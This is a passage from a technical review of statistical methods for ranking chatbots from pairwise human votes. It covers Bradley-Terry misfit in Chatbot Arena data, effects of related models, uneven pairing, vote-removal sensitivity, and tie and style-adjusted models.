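In a newer release, with votes from April to July 2025, the same ratio was 1.13. A given misfit raises the ratio above 1 in proportion to the number of votes per pair, and the newer data have about 90 votes per pair instead of 430, so the same misfit would produce a lower ratio. The estimated misfit is 1.8 points, with a range of roughly 1 to 2.4, so there is no sign that single scores describe the newer chatbots any better.

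Repeated votes by the same person can also push the ratio above 1, which would make these estimates too high. If repeated votes were the only problem and were about equally common in both releases, the two ratios should be similar. Instead, they differ by about as much as a real misfit of constant size would produce.

### Chatbots from the same family

Bakshi and colleagues then looked for a particular source of misfit. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs into four groups: two versions of the same model, two sizes from the same generation, other pairs from the same company, and unrelated models. They multiplied the score difference by a separate factor k for each group, making the log-odds k(w_i − w_j). They fixed k at 1 for unrelated pairs.

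| Pairs | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic against BTL, on 3 degrees of freedom, is 177.6 for the older votes and 13.3 for the newer ones (p = 0.004). Both remain significant after dividing by the ratios of 1.71 and 1.13 to allow for the extra variation in the votes. So votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other chatbots imply 60.3%.

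In the score-plus-noise picture, correlated noise could explain this. Two versions of one model have similar training and answer in similar ways, so a question that suits one tends to suit the other. Their noise terms are then correlated and partly cancel in the difference, so the stronger version wins more often than it would against an unrelated model with the same gap in skill. If unrelated chatbots have independent noise, a k of 1.37 implies a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar correlation in PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated several answers on one screen. The residual correlation between ratings was 0.50 for two versions of a model and 0.14 for unrelated models.

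This kind of misfit breaks the cycle condition without creating a majority cycle. In a loop of two relatives and an unrelated third chatbot, the log-odds add up to (k − 1) times the relatives' score difference. For the two Llamas, the loop sum from the direct and indirect win rates is 33 Elo points, less than a third of the sum in the running example. Strong transitivity can still fail. If the third chatbot is exactly level with the 8B model, the 70B model beats it 60.3% of the time, less than the 64.7% at which it beats the 8B model.

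Drift does not seem to cause the effect, since giving every chatbot a new score each week leaves the three factors at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. A common launch date does not seem to cause it either, because unrelated chatbots launched within 14 days of each other have a k of 0.99. The treatment of draws matters more, since counting them as half-wins, as the arena does, reduces the factors to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Related chatbots draw more often, with draws in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots.

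Bakshi and colleagues also measured how similar the answers are. In the 2025 votes, similarity of wording predicted one-sided results so well that the family labels added almost no information, though they did add some in the 2024 votes. The link between similar wording and one-sided results also counts against a theory in Xing (2026), which they cite, that voters pay limited attention and so split more evenly on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

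Relationships between models in the same family explain only a small part of the misfit. For the older votes, the total excess in Pearson's statistic is roughly 1,800, and the statistic of 177.6 is about a tenth of that. The proportion is about the same for the newer votes.

### Mixed languages and voters who disagree

The most sweeping criticism of a single ranking is *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the 2025 release, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 draws on 52 chatbots in 116 languages. They fitted one BTL ranking to all the votes and 388 others to votes grouped by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these. The rankings differed widely. For example, Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Scores were up to a hundred times as spread out within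 languages as in the global ranking. They conclude that what looks like noise in the votes is disagreement between internally consistent groups.

Several of their statistics would be much the same if BTL were true for everyone. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B's 40 wins cancel 40 of A's, so 80 of the 100 votes cancel however well the scores fit. They also give a 53% chance that the first chatbot on Arena's site beats the 50th, which is about 50 points below it. The chance is 57% on the usual Elo scale, but either figure shows only that the two chatbots are close.

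The wide spread of scores within languages may be largely an artefact of small groups. Moondra and colleagues accept groups of as few as 50 votes, but connecting 52 chatbots takes at least 51 links. A group that small has few loops or none, so scores can fit its votes almost perfectly and end up far apart. They also judge the fit on the same votes they used to estimate the scores. They compare the languages with random groups, which had a much smaller spread, but that comparison is informative only between groups of equal size.

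In the most striking result, a set of five rankings "covers" 96% of the votes at a margin where the global ranking covers 21%. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five rankings gives its winner a high enough probability. By that standard, a ranking with widely spread scores and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote.

Chatbots surely differ in how well they handle different languages, and a global ranking may serve a user writing in Thai badly, but these differences need not cause much misfit in the pooled votes. Suppose 77% of the votes are on English questions, the share LMSYS reported in early 2024. In English, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60%. In all other languages A is 200 Elo points weaker, while B and C are unchanged, and BTL holds within each group. In the pooled votes, A beats B 53.6% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 62.9%. BTL predicts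 63.4% for the last pair, so a difference of 200 points between languages leaves a misfit of half a percentage point. The much larger misfit in the programming and writing example required a difference of nearly 480 points between A and B.

The same arithmetic applies to voters with different tastes. Disagreement pulls pooled win rates towards 50%, and if it does so about equally for all pairs, a single set of scores with smaller gaps still fits. The scores fit poorly when voters disagree more about some pairs than others. Related models are an obvious case, since a voter who dislikes the style of one Llama model probably dislikes the other's too. This could explain a k of 1.26 by itself only if the score difference between two unrelated chatbots varied across voters and questions with a standard deviation of a little over 200 Elo points, and the difference between related ones did not vary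 at all. Bakshi and colleagues say that arena votes cannot separate this explanation from correlated noise within a single vote.

They checked the mix of questions. Restricting the older data to English left the three factors at 1.33, 1.17 and 1.11, and reweighting the votes so that related and unrelated pairs of models were compared on the same questions changed almost nothing. Letting the scores in the 2025 votes vary across 20 topics made the factors larger. Differences between questions within a topic could still contribute.

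The 2025 release does not identify individual voters. The log that ends in August 2024 has an identifier based on the voter's network address, which Chen and colleagues used to follow people over time. The identifier could also be used to keep only one vote per person for each pair of models. Running the test on those votes would show how much of the excess in Pearson's statistic comes from people voting more than once on the same pair.

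### Cycles in human votes

Direct reports of cycles are weak evidence. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, point to one in the arena's votes on questions with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more than half the time, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Gemini 2.0 Flash. They call such violations common in preference data, but they compare recorded win rates with 50% without allowing for chance. Three equally good chatbots would produce a cycle like this one time in four. If each chatbot in a real cycle beats the next 52% of the time, it takes about 6,000 votes on each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of finding all three win rates significantly above 50%.

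Gharat and colleagues also found that every data set they examined had a Condorcet winner, a model that beats each of the others more than half the time. Any cycles were therefore among the models ranked below it. In the image votes, the winner was an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models that can represent cycles give stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues' rejection on the arena votes used such models, so the votes probably contain some cyclic pattern, with an effect of around half a percentage point. Bakshi and colleagues tested flexible models, including one designed for cycles, on votes left out of the fit. These models improved log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote overall, and they did worse than plain BTL on pairs absent from the fit. Both studies would have detected large cycles involving many chatbots, but they could have missed a few isolated ones.

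Cycles are much easier to find when a language model is the judge, but these results do not carry over to human votes. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which deals with long answers to questions, GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle in 4.7% of the testable cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. In each of these cases, a single judge was inconsistent about three answers to the same question, whereas a leaderboard cycle concerns averages over many people and questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a broader definition that also includes cases where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal.

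Either kind of cycle can occur without the other. Averages can form a cycle even if every individual judgment comes from a consistent order, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this old result from voting theory to language models' choices. Position bias also differs between people and models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contrasts its annotators' bias of 5.1 points with the 25% to 75% reported for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

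### The age of the votes

All these results come from votes that are at least 16 months old.

| Study | Votes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Makur and Singh | up to 21 chatbots, at most 200 votes per pair | not stated; the paper appeared in 2025 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.49 million on 129 chatbots | not stated; probably April 2023 to August 2024 |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 1.8 million on 129 chatbots; 136,000 on 53 | April 2023 to August 2024; April to July 2025 |
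| Moondra and colleagues | 109,000 on 52 chatbots | April to July 2025 |
| Gharat and colleagues | arena votes on images | not stated; March 2025 or later, judging by the chatbots |

The probable dates for Tang and colleagues are based on the number of chatbots, which matches LMSYS's August 2024 release. Chen and colleagues also used that release in November 2026, so if these dates are right, three of the analyses draw on much the same votes and do not independently confirm one another.

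Nobody appears to have published a goodness-of-fit test on votes from 2026. The arena now starts some battles from ordinary conversations, which introduced new biases, and the leading chatbots' scores are now very close. The closer scores should make the family effect smaller, because the effect is proportional to the score difference. If the factor of 1.26 for models of different sizes in the same generation still holds and applies to the top two in the November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Gemini 4 Argon 51.3% of the time instead of 51.0%.

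## Judging how far a ranking depends on the model

A misfit of about two percentage points on a typical pair, as in the arena votes, may or may not change the ranking. Unless the BTL model holds, the true scores depend on which pairs the site chooses to compare, so two leaderboards with the same chatbots and the same voters can rank different chatbots first.

### What maximum likelihood estimates when BTL is false

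Write p_ij for the true probability that i beats j, and q_ij for the share of all votes that fall on that pair. With unlimited votes, maximum likelihood finds the scores that maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

q_ij [p_ij ln F(w_i − w_j) + p_ji ln F(w_j − w_i)],

where F is the logistic curve. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives one equation per competitor:

Σ_j q_ij [p_ij − F(w_i − w_j)] = 0.

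Each bracket is the gap between a true win rate and the fitted one. For each competitor, the gaps only have to sum to zero when weighted by the number of votes on each pair. The solution is the set of best-fitting scores, and LMSYS defines a chatbot's true score as its score in this set, whether or not BTL holds.

If BTL is true, the true scores make every bracket zero, so they solve the equations for any shares q. Otherwise, no scores make every bracket zero, and the solution changes with the shares.

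In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A beats C 65%. The table keeps these rates fixed and changes only how often A is compared with B.

| A–B votes for every 100 on each other pair | Best-fitting gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 400 | A leads by 59 Elo points |
| 100 | A leads by 36 |
| 50 | A leads by 19 |
| 25 | level |
| 10 | B leads by 19 |
| almost none | B leads by 40 |

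The direct votes put A 70 points above B, but B does better than A against C, and those votes put B 40 points ahead. The maximum likelihood estimate falls between the two, at a point that depends on how many votes support each, so it can change even though no voter in the table has changed a preference.

### Balanced pairings and copies

When every pair has the same number of votes, the shares cancel and the equations become Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j F(w_i − w_j). Including a term for j = i adds one half to both sides. The right-hand side is then f(w_i), where f(x) = Σ_j F(x − w_j) is the same increasing function for every competitor. A competitor with a higher sum of win probabilities therefore has a higher score.

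Dividing that total, without the extra half, by the number of opponents gives the Borda score, a competitor's average win probability against all the others. So in a balanced round robin, BTL ranks competitors by total wins, and therefore by Borda score, even if the BTL model is false and the gaps between its scores are distorted.

Tang and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, in which the site may draw some competitors more often than others, as long as it draws the two sides of each comparison independently. The scores then follow a weighted average win rate that gives more weight to frequent opponents. In the running example, A and B are level if the site draws C four times as often as A or B.

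The ranking from a round robin depends on which models are entered, even when every pair meets equally often. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 65% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and m identical copies of C enter under different names. In one full round, A's expected number of wins is 0.6 + 0.65m and B's is 0.4 + 0.7m. With one copy of C, A leads by 1.25 to 1.10. With four copies, A and B tie at 3.2. With five, B leads by 3.90 to 3.85, or about 5 Elo points, although A still beats B 60% of the time.

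If the BTL model were true, the copies would change nothing. They matter here because A beats B but does worse than B against C, which violates strong transitivity. When strong transitivity holds, the better of two competitors does at least as well against every opponent, so no choice of opponents can reverse their order in a balanced round robin.

Leaderboards list several versions and sizes of the same model, which aren't identical but tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. A company that enters six versions gives its style six times the influence on other models' averages. Huang cites a related finding by Perlitz and colleagues that, on benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate, a model rises when many slightly weaker near-copies of it are added.

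### When the BTL and Borda orders differ

BTL and Borda scores give the same order when the BTL scores are estimated by maximum likelihood, but the orders can differ with other estimation methods. Makur and Singh, like Karlé and Tyagi, estimate the scores from a random walk. With five copies of C, this method puts A ahead of B by 2 Elo points, while maximum likelihood and the Borda scores put B ahead.

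Makur and Singh ask how small the misfit can be when such a reversal occurs. They construct a series of increasingly large fields, with every pair compared, in which competitor 1 has the higher Borda count and competitor 2 has the higher random-walk score. As the number n of competitors grows, the misfit per pair shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a fixed number of votes per pair, the critical threshold (the smallest misfit that some test can detect reliably) shrinks at the same rate. A barely detectable misfit may therefore be large enough to reverse two competitors.

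This result is about specially constructed fields of competitors, and it gives a rate rather than a figure for, say, a hundred chatbots. The two competitors are also already close. Makur and Singh's Borda count sums over all opponents, and the lead in that sum stays constant as the field grows, so a lead of 0.5 among a hundred competitors is only half a percentage point in average win rate.

Uneven pairing can do far more damage. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players who satisfy strong transitivity, with player 1 the best and player 5 the worst. Only four pairs ever meet, all equally often:

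| Pair that meets | Win rate of the first-named | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 798 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 147 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 798 |

The fit places player 2 at 154 points above player 5 and player 3 at 798 points above player 5, so it ranks player 3 above player 2 by 644 points. However, if players 2 and 3 met, player 2 would win 60% of the time. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, just as player 3 does, but players 2 and 5 never play each other.

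Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games and calculated bootstrap intervals as the arena has done, by refitting the scores to 100 random resamples of the games. Relative to player 5, player 2's interval was 125 to 203 points and player 3's was 726 to 813. Someone reading these intervals would be very confident in the wrong order. A goodness-of-fit test would not help, because the four pairs that played among the five players form a tree.

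The arena's comparison graph has many loops, so errors that large are unlikely there, but its pairing is uneven in a similar direction. In the arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, strong chatbots tended to meet other strong ones, with a correlation of 0.37 between the scores of the two chatbots in a battle.

### The arena's weights and robust intervals

LMSYS corrects for uneven pairing by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing its pair. A vote on a pair drawn a tenth as often then counts ten times as much. This makes the best-fitting scores the same as under uniform pairing, so if all pairs have votes, the ranking again matches the Borda order in the long run.

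In the running example, suppose A and B have 1,000 votes against each other and each has 10,000 against C. Without weights, B leads A by 19 Elo points, with a 95% interval of 9 points either way. With weights, A leads B by 36 points, give or take 15. Both intervals exclude zero, but neither result is a mistake, because the unweighted fit estimates the best-fitting gap under the site's own pairing and the weighted fit estimates the gap under equal pairing.

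The "sandwich" formula for standard errors makes the second interval valid. The ordinary formula estimates the variance of the scores as H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood. That is correct if BTL is true and every vote has the same weight. The sandwich formula is H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where J measures how much the votes' contributions to the equations actually vary. In the example, the ordinary formula would count 1,000 votes, each with a weight of ten, as 10,000 votes and give an interval of ±6 points instead of ±15.

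LMSYS checked by simulation that its intervals contain the true scores as often as they should, but it generated the simulated votes from a BTL model. If BTL is false, a chatbot has no single skill score that is independent of its opponents. The interval then covers only the best-fitting score for a particular list of competitors and a particular way of pairing them. When five more versions of C join the site, that score changes, and the old interval may not contain the new score.

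Weighting the votes also doesn't help with pairs that have no votes. The older arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed cover 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 chatbots. BTL therefore infers the win rate for most pairs from other comparisons, and the argument that links BTL to total wins no longer applies.

It is also unclear how consistently the arena has used these weights. The leaderboard calculation that Huang reproduces from the arena's public notebook has weights for ties but none for how often a pair met. Anyone who refits the published votes should try it with and without the weights for how often a pair met.

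LMSYS introduced adaptive pairing to reduce the number of votes needed, but it made little difference for scores. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the scores to a set precision took 16,400 votes with adaptive pairing and 17,200 with random pairing. The reduction was larger for the table of pairwise win rates, which took 4,400 votes with adaptive pairing and 6,800 with random pairing. A site that mainly publishes scores would need only slightly more votes with near-uniform pairing, and its ranking would depend less on BTL.

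### Uneven sampling and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of the arena's sampling. It combines data from several sources, covering about two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that between January and March 2025, the highest share of a day's battles in which a single model took part was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. It also reports that 205 of the 243 models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in battles, while the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The proportion retired was 88% for open-weight models, 89% for fully open-source ones and 80% for proprietary ones.

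If BTL held, uneven sampling would make some scores less precise but would not bias them. Otherwise, a frequent opponent influences the fit as copies of C do. Retirement has a more lasting effect because a retired model is never compared with later ones, and no weighting can replace those missing votes.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the danger with two simulations. In the first, four models compete in 2,000 battles on two kinds of task, and the mix shifts from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. The ranking when D leaves halfway is completely different from the ranking when all four models stay to the end.

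The pooled votes in this simulation do not follow BTL, so the fitted scores depend on the schedule. Singh and colleagues call the ranking without retirement the true one, but it too would change with a different mix of tasks. The simulated preferences are also extreme. The gap between B and D changes by 622 Elo points from one task to the other, many times the gap between first and 22nd place in the November ranking. The simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how much it did so on the arena.

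In the second simulation, seven models follow BTL. The fit recovers their correct order from 2,000 battles when every pair can meet, but puts four of the seven in the wrong places when only certain pairs can. BTL holds in both cases, so a failure of BTL does not explain the errors. More votes will correct the order if a chain of comparisons still connects all the models, but no number of votes can place two groups relative to each other if they never meet. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other.

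In a published reply, Arena said that it samples the best models more often, whichever company they come from, because this makes the site better to use. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. Arena did not discuss the two simulations, and its reason for the sampling does not answer the statistical concern, since the sampling can still affect the scores.

Most of the reply concerns another complaint, that large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Arena estimates that this practice gives an advantage of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores, so it would exist even if BTL were exactly true.

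Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested how much one model's presence matters, using a public sample of 57,477 real arena votes on 64 chatbots. They removed the chatbot that most influenced the ranking, along with its votes, which were 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining chatbots, 28 changed place, one of them by ten places.

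Some of that movement is noise. By a rough calculation, removing 6.2% of these votes at random would shift a typical score by about 2 Elo points, enough to swap neighbouring chatbots but not to move one ten places. However, a chatbot with most of its votes against the removed one could move that far by chance. The result therefore suggests that the ranking depends on which chatbots are included, but it does not measure how much of that dependence comes from the model's misfit.

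### How few votes can change first place

Rankings can also be fragile even when the statistical model fits well. Singh and colleagues entered the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice under different names. One entry scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other language models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Poor fit cannot explain the gap, because the two entries have the same true win rate against every opponent.

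The most striking figures of this kind come from studies that look for the most damaging votes to remove. Huang asked how few votes one has to drop before a different model comes first. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the score gap between two models, using a first-order approximation.
2. Drop the votes that contribute most to the gap.
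3. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the refit, every reported change is real. The search may still overlook a smaller set of votes that would do the same.

The 0.003% mentioned earlier is two votes in the arena sample. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing both votes moved that version past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

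Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the search to added or reversed votes. The table shows how many votes each study had to drop or reverse to change which model ranked first.

| Data | Votes | Dropped (Huang) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
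| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two studies sometimes report very different numbers of dropped votes, as they do for WebDev Arena, which compares chatbots on building web pages. Each number is an upper limit on the fewest votes that would need to be dropped, so the lower one is more informative.

Huang suggests that MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions, is more robust because experts judged the answers. Expert judging may help, but MT-bench also has only six models, so close rivals are less likely. In the tennis data, which have ten players and no expert judges, changing first place also takes more than 2% of the matches.

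Dropping two votes can change the leader only if the top two models' scores are almost equal. Suppose a chatbot with 3,000 votes loses to a weak opponent that it should beat 90% of the time. Dropping that loss raises its score by about a quarter of an Elo point. Dropping two such losses raises it by about half a point, while the score's standard error is about 7 points. When the top two scores are that close, their confidence intervals already show that the order is uncertain.

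Oyarhoseini and colleagues' other results support this reading. When they also required the overtaking model's whole confidence interval to end up above that of the model it overtook, 13 times as many changes were needed on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on the arena sample, the number of dropped votes rose from 2 to 19. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of chatbots, whereas 30 random changes left the ranking almost as it was.

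Larger samples do not remove this kind of sensitivity. If a chatbot wins half its votes against equal opponents, dropping 1% of its votes, all of them losses, raises its score by 3.5 Elo points, whether it has a thousand votes or a million. More votes shrink the confidence interval but not this effect. Huang found cases where one model was the sole leader even after allowing for bootstrap intervals, but lost that position when a small fraction of votes was removed. This matters if the analyst has reason to think that a similar fraction of votes is careless or fake. Someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard could exploit both near-ties and uneven pairing.

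### Telling a near-tie from a false model

The number of votes one must drop to change a ranking is a poor measure of how much the ranking depends on BTL, as the running example shows. With 10,000 votes on each pair, A leads B by 36 points. Erasing that lead would require dropping about 1,500 of A's wins over B, or 5% of all votes, a larger share than for any data set in the table above. The lead is very secure by that standard, but B would be ahead if the site had collected only 1,000 votes between A and B, or if five copies of C had taken part instead of one.

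Two equally good chatbots under a true BTL model are the opposite case. A few votes decide which ranks first, but changing the pairing moves their scores only by chance. Collecting more votes is the right response when two chatbots differ slightly in skill, but in the running example it would only narrow the interval.

To find out which problem affects a given place in a ranking, an analyst can change the pairing and see what happens:

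1. Fit the scores to the votes as they are, and again with equal weight on every pair that has votes.
2. Leave out one chatbot at a time, then one company's chatbots at a time, and refit.
3. Simulate votes from the fitted BTL scores with the real vote counts, and repeat the first two steps on each simulated data set.

The simulations show how far scores move by chance when BTL is true. If the gap between two chatbots' scores moves much further on the real votes, it depends on the model, and the analyst should say which pairing the published order assumes. If the gap's confidence interval includes zero, the two chatbots are too close to separate with the votes available, whether or not the gap also depends on the model.

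The misfit found so far suggests a modest effect on the arena's ranking. If the misfit is 1.9 percentage points on a typical pair and unrelated from one pair to the next, and each chatbot gets most of its votes against 20 opponents, its score would differ by about 3 Elo points from the score it would get if it were paired equally often with every other chatbot. The gap between two chatbots would differ by about 4 points. That could easily reorder places seven to ten in the November ranking, which are almost level, but it would seldom reverse Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon. The effect could be larger if the misfits go in the same direction for a whole family of chatbots, because adding or retiring that family would then shift a rival's score more than adding or retiring a few unrelated opponents would.

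## Choosing a ranking method when the model is rejected

After an analyst rejects the one-score model, the best replacement depends on the cause of the misfit. For example, a method that models draws does not account for cycles. Modeling cycles requires more votes than most pairs have.

| Source of the misfit | Method | Order it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | a separate probability for draws | a full order |
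| Related chatbots | correlated noise, or a factor for each type of relationship | a full order |
| Formatting and length | style-adjusted scores | a full order, for answers of equal style |
| Mixed questions | separate scores for each group of questions | one order per group |
| Cycles | vector scores, or a score part plus a cyclic part | sometimes only an order of blocks |
| Unknown | average win rate against fixed opponents | a full order, for those opponents |

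### Draws

Tie models give draws their own probability instead of counting them as half-wins. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, the voter declares a draw whenever the two performances differ by less than a threshold η. Chatbot i beats j with probability F(w_i − w_j − η), where F is the logistic curve. The Davidson model of 1970 makes the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss proportional to e^(w_i), νe^((w_i + w_j)/2) and e^(w_j), where ν sets how common draws are.

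The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both make draws rarer as the gap in skill grows. If equally skilled chatbots draw 35% of the time, chatbots 200 Elo points apart should draw 26% of the time under Rao–Kupper and 32% under Davidson. In arena votes, the share of draws hardly depends on the gap, so a single tie parameter fits badly. Stoica and colleagues therefore let the tie threshold η_ij vary from pair to pair. They estimate a short list of numbers g_i for each chatbot and set η_ij = g_i·φ_j + g_j·φ_i, where the φ are fixed lists of cosines.

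One study fitted 30 statistical models to 1.37 million arena votes on 129 chatbots. The table shows the typical gap between predicted and recorded counts for a pair of chatbots under four versions of the Rao–Kupper model. The two error columns use different sets of votes, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Version | Numbers estimated | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on a held-out tenth |
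|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| Ten tie numbers per chatbot | 1,419 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Twenty tie numbers per chatbot | 2,709 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| Twenty, plus correlated noise | 3,225 | 17.9 | 55.8 |

Using ten numbers per chatbot improves predictions on held-out data, but using twenty eliminates the gain. Stoica and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, yet they display the ranking from the largest version.

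The choice of ranking method has little effect on the order. The rankings from all 30 models have Kendall correlations of 0.96 to 1 with one another. Even at 0.96, two rankings agree on 98% of pairs, and the top chatbots keep their places in every ranking.

A tie model also can't account for votes that break the cycle condition. In the Davidson model, the ratio of wins to losses is e^(w_i − w_j) whatever the value of ν, so the decisive votes must still meet that condition. The Rao–Kupper model is slightly more flexible, because a higher threshold makes the decisive votes more one-sided. Versions of the same chatbot draw 44% of the time and unrelated chatbots 35%. For small gaps in skill, that difference would multiply the log-odds between versions by 1.44/1.35, or 1.07, a small part of the factor of 1.37 in the older arena votes. A tie model is worth the added complexity when someone needs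 to predict draws, but for a ranking alone it is simpler to drop them.

### Related chatbots

To represent similar chatbots, Stoica and colleagues divide each score difference by the standard deviation of the noise difference:

z_ij = (w_i − w_j)/√(σ_ii + σ_jj − 2σ_ij).

Here σ_ii is the variance of chatbot i's noise, and σ_ij is the covariance of that noise with chatbot j's. The log-odds are z_ij instead of w_i − w_j. Correlated noise shrinks the denominator, which makes the votes more one-sided, as happens with votes between versions of one model.

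This model still supports a full order because the chatbot with the higher score always wins more than half the time. It also satisfies moderate transitivity, meaning that A's standardised lead over C is at least the smaller of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. This holds because the standard deviation of the noise difference between A and C is at most the sum of those for A and B and for B and C. The running example meets this condition, and correlated noise can reproduce it exactly with A first, B second and C third.

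So many covariances are difficult to estimate. When Stoica and colleagues added correlated noise to the plain BTL model, the error on the votes used for fitting fell from 35.1 to 17.3, but the error on held-out data rose from 30.0 to 30.4. The three family factors that Bakshi and colleagues estimated are a better choice. They add three numbers instead of 516, and all three were above 1 in both releases of arena votes.

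### Formatting and length

Style adjustment adds the visible features of the two answers to the BTL model:

log-odds that i beats j = w_i − w_j + Σ γ_f Δ_f.

Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature in the votes. The adjusted score w_i estimates how chatbot i would do if both answers had the same style.

The most detailed recent test comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after adjusting for other formatting, and 11% higher odds after also adjusting for length and language. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 16.8%. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at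 least ten places.

On 27 July 2026, turning on style control in Compar:IA's live leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The BTL model's misfit to the arena votes shifts scores by only a few Elo points, so the decision to adjust for style can matter far more.

Style adjustment changes what the ranking measures but does little to correct misfit. If each chatbot always used the same amount of bold text, the style term would be a difference between two fixed numbers, and the ordinary scores would absorb it without any loss of fit. Only variation in style from answer to answer can cause misfit, and with the 19% figure, it would shift a 60% win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

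It is unclear whether the new question is a better one. Bold text may sway voters regardless of content, or better chatbots may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes part of their quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of benchmark results, on 38 models. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the results show no sign that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to measured capability.

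The weights are also an assumption. In conversations with a single question, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in longer conversations. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible because neither is correct for every reader. Arena's leaderboard data for 16 July 2026 already include raw and style-controlled rankings, both overall and for French.

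### Mixed questions

If the misfit comes from pooling different kinds of question, the analyst can fit a separate set of scores to each kind. This removes the misfit entirely in the earlier example, where A ranks first on programming and last on writing. A programmer and a novelist would each be better served by the ranking for their own work than by the pooled one.

The likelihood-ratio test for changes over time also works here if groups of questions replace the time windows. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the results, since searching hundreds of possible groups will always turn up some surprising rankings.

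Ranking chatbots separately by language makes their scores less precise, because each score rests on fewer votes. The standard error of a chatbot's score is about 11 Elo points with 1,000 votes and 35 with 100. Dividing a leaderboard's votes among ten languages therefore roughly triples the error of a typical score, and the increase is larger for languages with fewer votes.

A compromise is to write each group's score as the overall score plus a deviation, and to shrink the deviation towards zero when the group has few votes. Suppose chatbots' true deviations in some language have a standard deviation of 30 Elo points, and the deviation estimated from the votes has a standard error of 35. The best estimate is then 30²/(30² + 35²), or a little over 40%, of the deviation estimated from the votes. A chatbot that appears 50 points better in that language than overall would have about 21 points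 added to its overall score.

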